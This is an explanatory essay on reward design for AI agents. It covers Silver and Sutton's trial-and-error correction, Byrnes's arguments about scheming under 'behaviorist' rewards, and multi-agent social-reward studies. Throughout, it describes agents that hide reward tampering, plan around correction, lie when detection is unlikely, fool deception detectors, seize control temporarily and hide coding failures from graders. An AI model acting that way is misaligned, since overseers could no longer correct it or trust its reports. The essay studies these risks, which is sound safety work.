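Silver and Sutton argue that users can correct a bad reward function by trial and error. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm them, they would change the reward long before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. People similarly revise the targets they set for each other after somebody games the system. Silver and Sutton concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. They also expect the slowness of real-world experiments to limit how quickly AI can improve itself.

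Byrnes agrees that this works for now. Developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. In a reply to a reader, he said he expected companies to fix the dishonesty of 2025 models this way. He thinks the method will fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, much as people pack a lunch when they expect the cafeteria to be closed.

If the user notices the paint shaker on the first day and takes the tracker back, the agent has still gained 50, so the attempt was worthwhile. If the agent hides the shaker well enough that the chance of discovery is only 1% a day, the trick lasts 100 days on average and earns 5,000. Quick discovery limits the damage but still leaves the agent a reason to try. A penalty for tampering, like one for lying, works only if the offense is detected.

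Correcting an agent through feedback may have no effect once it has copied itself to another computer or taken control of its own reward function. Byrnes points out that people sometimes change their own rewards. For example, someone who wants to avoid opioid addiction may take naltrexone, which blocks the reward from opioids. That person puts a learned aim, staying free of addiction, ahead of a built-in reward. An AI agent could likewise act to protect an aim it had learned, including from its users' corrections.

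Rewarding an agent only for results within the next hour would reduce its motive for long schemes, but it would also prevent the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Their reply is therefore convincing for visible, reversible mistakes, such as a growing pile of paperclips, but much less convincing for tampering that the agent has a reason to hide.

### Who controls the drives

| | LeCun | Silver and Sutton |
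|---|---|---|
| Who sets the drives | The designer writes the intrinsic costs, and the configurator sets their weights | The user states a goal and gives feedback, which adjusts the reward network |
| When they can change | The costs never change, but their weights can change with each task | At any time while the agent is learning |
| What tampering could gain | A lower cost from misleading sensors or different weights | A higher reward from false measurements or manipulated feedback |

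If LeCun's agent judges every plan by its present costs, it has less reason to rewrite its cost function than to give it misleading inputs. Suppose the delivery robot evaluates a plan to delete its heat cost and then drive past the furnace. The world model predicts that the robot will overheat, and the present heat cost still counts against the plan. The robot has more reason to cover its heat sensor if the cost depends only on the sensor's reading, because the world model would predict a low reading from the covered sensor.

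Silver and Sutton's agent could earn more reward by changing the reward rule itself, because the rule is meant to change. If the agent persuaded the user to care more about steps, and the weight rose from 0.5 to 5 per thousand steps, the extra 2,000 steps from the evening walks would earn 10 instead of 1, though the user would be no fitter. The network would have difficulty distinguishing such persuasion from honest advice, because both leave the user satisfied.

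A fixed cost does not have this weakness, but any mistake the designer makes in it is permanent. If the rule for recognising pain missed people who suffer silently, the agent could learn a lot about them without ever finding their pain unpleasant. LeCun's ban on outside changes, which would protect the rule from hackers, would also prevent engineers from correcting it.

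## Social rewards for machines

LeCun's proposed rule for recognising pain would make an agent's reward depend on what happens to someone else. Researchers have already trained simulated agents with rewards of this general kind, mostly in small games where agents gather apples to eat. The agents often learn to cooperate, but small differences in the reward can determine how they divide the work and the apples.

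### Envy and guilt

In the game Cleanup, five agents each get a reward of 1 for every apple they eat. Apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean waste out of a river, and cleaning brings no reward. In another game, Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can fire a beam that takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from that of the agent it hits. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly in both games because each agent gains by eating while the others clean or hold back.

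Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added a penalty for inequality, using a formula from behavioural economics:

utility = own reward − α × average shortfall − β × average lead

The shortfall is how far the agent is behind another agent, or 0 if it is ahead. The lead is how far it is ahead, or 0 if it is behind. The formula averages each over all the other agents. The parameter α measures something like envy, and β measures something like guilt.

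Suppose an agent has 6 apples and the others have 10, 2, 2 and 2. Its average shortfall is 4/4 = 1 and its average lead is 12/4 = 3. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, its utility is 6 − 5 − 0.15 = 0.85. If it fires at the leader, its own total drops to 5 and the leader's to −40. It then has no shortfall and an average lead of 13.5, so its utility rises to 5 − 0.68 = 4.32, while the group's total falls from 22 to −29.

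In the real games, the agents eat at different moments, so the formula compares running totals that give older rewards progressively less weight. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five guilty agents came to clean consistently. Envy did not help there, since punishing an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, a single envious agent could fine the others often enough to make them hold back, but the fines wasted much of what the group gained.

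The penalties stopped helping when the researchers delayed them. This suggests that they work much like the thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' grid, by lowering the reward right after a harmful choice instead of hundreds of steps later.

Guilt and envy both had drawbacks. Selfish agents could easily exploit guilty ones, so guilty agents had to make up most of the group for cooperation to last. In a separate two-player game, envious agents pressed a button that removed the other player's apples, although they gained nothing by it.

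The results also depend on the set-up. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in a four-player version of Cleanup. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that, in a two-player version, agents that combined altruism with a preference for fairness collected significantly more than agents with inequity aversion alone.

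### Rewards for influencing others

Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the others' rewards, which an agent outside a simulation usually cannot do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewarded an agent for changing what another agent does:

influence = sum over the other agent's actions of p(action | what I did) × ln[p(action | what I did) / p(action)]

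Here p(action) is the other agent's average probability of that action across all the moves the first agent could have made. Suppose the other agent would go left or right with equal probability, but goes left 90% of the time after seeing the first agent's move. The influence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

In one run of Cleanup, an agent with the influence reward walked only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their own view. In another test, an agent could eat from an endless supply of apples or open a box in which a second agent was trapped. It opened the box in 88% of runs with the influence reward and never without it.

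| Social reward | Group's reward in Cleanup | Group's reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, calculated from the others' actual policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, estimated with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every kind of influence reward beat having no social reward, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. A more serious weakness is that the formula does not account for whether the other agent welcomes the influence. The first agent would have earned the same 0.37 if it had scared the other away from an apple and into going right 90% of the time.

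Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this and consider influence through messages safer, because a listener rewarded only for apples can ignore messages that don't help it find any. The agents most influenced by messages did tend to earn more reward. But these agents met repeatedly, so one that sent false messages would have lost its influence. Jaques and colleagues note that this protection is missing when agents meet only once.

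Another option is to reward an agent for giving others more choices. An agent would earn this reward by opening a box for someone, but not by blocking their path. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) reports that agents trained this way could help a partner without knowing the partner's goals, and in some cases did better than agents trained to help through direct supervision.

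### Evolving a social reward

Researchers designed all these rewards by hand. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested whether simulated evolution could find a social reward. They gave agents a small neural network that took in every player's recent rewards and produced an extra reward for the agent using it.

When each agent had its own network and selection favoured the agents that earned most, the networks evolved to promote selfish behaviour, and the groups did no better in Cleanup than groups without social rewards. When all five players shared a network and selection favoured networks whose groups earned the most in total, the groups did about as well as Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents. Separate networks also worked when the researchers matched cooperative agents with one another.

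As with Ackley's edited creatures, the result depended on whether the search scored individuals or groups. A developer who wants a machine to care about others therefore has to score the search on what happens to the others too. The best social reward also differed between games. Rewarding agents when others were rewarded was enough in Cleanup, but Harvest seemed to need a more complicated rule.

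### Knowing about a need and caring about it

An agent can have information that its partner is starving and still not share its food. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) showed this with agents that receive Keramati and Gutkin's reward for a fall in drive. Two agents lose energy over time, but only one has food, and at each step it can eat the food or pass it to its partner. An agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low.

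With this reward alone, passing food has a cost and no benefit. An owner with high energy that passes instead of eating has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. Letting it see its partner's energy level made no difference, and it still rarely shared. Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's drive to the owner's:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

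Feeding a hungry partner now lowered the owner's drive by 0.5 × 2.95, or about 1.47, and the owners learned to share. Owners that could not see their partner's energy passed food often as a precaution, while those that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner needed it.

In another experiment, the owner had to infer its partner's energy from a simulated facial expression. It learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied that rule to its partner. In a version where the owner had to carry the food along a corridor, pairs survived for about 350 steps when the owner only knew about the need, 2,147 when it only shared the drive, and up to 2,812 when it did both. The inference worked because both agents made the same expressions for the same needs. Even owners with an untrained, random rule kept their partners alive for more than 1,000 steps on average,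 which Yoshida and Man did not expect and could not fully explain.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, used a similar idea in larger groups. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses that prediction to judge how well the others are doing. In Cleanup, agents that judged each other this way usually produced about as much as agents that could see each other's true rewards.

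In their study, the most productive group consisted of agents that saw the others' true rewards and were rewarded for keeping their average high. It collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest got no apples. Jaques and colleagues had found the same problem in agents that pursued the group's total reward. The study of four-player Cleanup found it too, with one agent taking most of the apples while another cleaned. An agent that adds up everyone's rewards gains nothing from a more even division of them.

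Inequity-averse agents that estimated each other's rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but all five shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. These agents also accounted for each player's expected future reward. Without such a forecast, an agent that has just eaten seems much better off than one that is cleaning, even if apples are about to grow for the cleaner. But when agents could see only the area around them, the forecast led them to react to inequalities that did not exist, and cooperation collapsed.

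The method assumes that the same events are good for everyone. Mohamed and colleagues relaxed this assumption slightly by making apples twice as rewarding for two of the five agents, and the agents still cooperated. They expect the method to fail when agents' rewards come from different events. This would be a serious problem for a machine that has to care about people, because a system that never eats has no reward of its own to help it judge a person's hunger.

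Some researchers have tried to reward something closer to approval. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), agents playing the game Cleanup observe how their contribution compares with the group's and get an extra reward that depends on this comparison. Contribution is measured by counting cleaned squares, which is much easier to specify than another person's good opinion.

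### Byrnes's case for a new field

Byrnes wants researchers to work out which parts of human social instincts could make an AI system care about people. He has called for a field of reward function design that would combine neuroscience, AI and safety research. Neuroscientists would look for the circuits behind compassion and norm-following in the hypothalamus and brainstem, regions he says AI-minded neuroscientists mostly ignore. AI researchers would look for kinds of reward function that nobody has tried. If no reward function could make a powerful agent care about people, he would want to know that too.

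A reader suggested searching for good reward functions in multi-agent simulations, much as Wang and colleagues did. Byrnes replied, as he had to Silver and Sutton, that searching doesn't help if every candidate is dangerous, so researchers first need a theory of what a safe reward function could look like. He would then use experiments to set the strengths of the different drives, because he sees no way to calculate them in advance.

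His main theoretical distinction is based on the reward function's inputs. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the outside world. Game scores, unit tests and human ratings of answers are examples.

Byrnes argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that such rewards will eventually produce agents that behave well only when they might get caught. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 for telling the truth, 1 for an undetected lie, and -10 for a detected lie. Lying then earns more on average than telling the truth whenever the chance of detection is below about 9%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to about 1%, but the agent still gains from lies that are unlikely to be detected, and it learns to recognise them during training.

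Developers could set traps, giving the agent fake chances to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. If a riot later leaves the gate open and unguarded, the prisoner will still walk out, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail, not that freedom is bad. Byrnes also doubts that an agent would settle on "follow the rules" just because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

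Byrnes concedes that his argument is not conclusive, because training does not always find the strategy that earns the most reward. The argument is also about what an agent would do if it were sure it would not be caught, so good monitoring could still stop an agent that wants to misbehave.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

People often feel bad about harm that nobody could trace to them. Byrnes imagines a button that would hurt aliens too far away for him to see or hear, and he would not want to press it because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant. In his theory, thought assessors make this possible by responding to activity in the brain's model of the world. A machine could have a similar reward if a detector read its internal activity and penalised it for planning to deceive someone.

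A reward based on an agent's internal activity does not necessarily make the agent kind. Curiosity rewards, for example, are based on the agent's prediction errors, and Byrnes thinks such rewards make an agent harder to align.

The obvious danger is that the agent learns to fool the detector. If training lowers a language model's reward whenever a detector finds signs of deception, the model can improve its reward by deceiving less or by representing deception in a way that the detector misses. In the second case, developers would lose one of their best tools for finding out what the model is doing. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees that this danger makes the straightforward version a very bad idea for language models.

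He thinks a more brain-like design could avoid the most direct form of the problem by keeping beliefs and desires separate. The part that models the world would learn only from its prediction errors. Rewards would change how attractive each plan seems but not directly change how the system represents deception, so they would not push it to hide deception from the detector.

Shortly after publishing this argument, Byrnes added a correction. Separating beliefs from desires removes the pressure to invent hidden deception, but if the system already has a way of deceiving people that the detector misses, and tries it by chance, the reward would make it more likely to do so again.

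A reader suggested that the human version might be robust because knowing how other people feel is useful in many ways. Byrnes replied that the knowledge can stay accurate while losing its connection to the reward. For example, a manager may know that layoffs will hurt people but learn to think only about headcount. Another reader proposed changing only the parts of a neural network that hold desires, but it is unclear whether a language model has such parts.

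### Desires about conduct

Byrnes also distinguishes desires about how the world ends up from desires about how one acts along the way. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips and also values people being in control at 50 points. It can ask for permission and make 80 paperclips, or seize the factory, make 100 and then hand back control.

| | Ask for permission | Seize the factory and return it |
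|---|---|---|
| Counting control only at the end | 80 + 50 = 130 | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| Counting control throughout | 80 + 50 = 130 | 100 + 0 = 100 |

An agent that judges only the final state seizes the factory, while one that cares about people staying in control does not. Pride can also depend on more than the final state, because a person who imagines a friend's approval gets the reward while acting, whatever the result.

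Byrnes still expects powerful agents to have some desires about the distant future, because long projects depend on them. The two kinds of desire can compete. If seizing the factory produced 200 paperclips, the agent in the example would do it after all. The agent also has to judge for itself whether people are in control, and it might accept a plan that leaves them only nominally in control.

### Training desires too little or too much

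Even a good reward function leaves open how closely an agent's desires should match it. The cleaning robot, for example, gets a reward for reaching its charging dock. If training stops early, it may still head for green lamps. If training continues long enough, it may discover that it can set off the dock's sensor with a magnet. Byrnes calls the first problem under-sculpting, which leaves goal misgeneralisation uncorrected, and the second over-sculpting, which encourages specification gaming.

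People sometimes benefit from desires that their rewards have not fully shaped. Someone who refuses to try an addictive drug never learns how rewarding it is, so they never come to want it. Compassion may be protected in a similar way. In Byrnes's theory, the circuit that recognises other people learns mainly when they are physically present, so a person does not gradually learn that cheating an absent friend is harmless.

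A designer could likewise stop an agent's desires from changing in certain situations. Byrnes thinks stopping all such learning at a fixed time is too crude, but has no general rule for choosing the situations. The agent's desires would also depend more on what it happened to experience before the learning stopped.

### Copying human instincts

Human social instincts produce status-seeking, self-deception and cruelty to outsiders as well as kindness, but a designer would not have to copy all of them. Setting a minimum of 0 for friendliness in Byrnes's formula would remove the pleasure in an enemy's suffering, but the agent could still stop caring about somebody by ceasing to count them as a friend. Byrnes observes that nearly every human drive causes serious problems when extremely strong or extremely weak, so the designer would also have to find a safe strength for each drive they copied.

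Byrnes warns that an AI system might feel compassion for other AI systems but not for people, and that tests might miss this because the real world always differs from test conditions. The methods of Yoshida and Man and of Mohamed and colleagues could make this bias more likely, because an agent that understands others by comparing them with itself should understand a copy of itself best.

A reader objected more generally that any imperfect reward invites gaming, whether or not it depends on internal activity. Byrnes accepts that his pessimistic argument applies to at least some rewards of the second kind. He describes them only as a research direction that is not obviously doomed.

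### Whether human text is enough

Language models may not need built-in social rewards. They learn from text in which people comfort, thank and forgive one another, and post-training then favours helpful and honest answers. Byrnes considers the objection that developers train models on human preferences all the time without producing models that want to escape and stage coups.

In 2025, he replied that most of a language model's abilities came from pretraining, while training on human preferences mainly made its answers more polite and relevant. When a model with such weak reward training exploits a flaw in the reward, it usually produces harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" repeated many times, but a powerful learner could exploit the same flaw with a clever plan. He added that most training tasks were short, so long-term schemes had little to gain.

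He was more worried about rewards for answers that a program can check, because models trained this way had already lied and cheated. He expects more of this training to weaken the good behaviour that models learn from human text. His reassurance about 2025 models is weaker now that developers rely much more on such rewards.

Suppose that when a coding model fails to solve a problem, it admits the failure 95% of the time and hides it 5% of the time. If hiding the failure earns a reward twice as often as admitting it, and each round of training uses only the rewarded answers, the share of hidden failures rises from 5% to 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and 63% over five rounds. If a better grader rewarded hiding half as often as admitting, the share would fall to 2.6% after one round. More reward training need not erode what a model learned from people, but the result depends on which behaviour the grader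 rewards. A grader that checks only the answer will sometimes reward a well-hidden failure.
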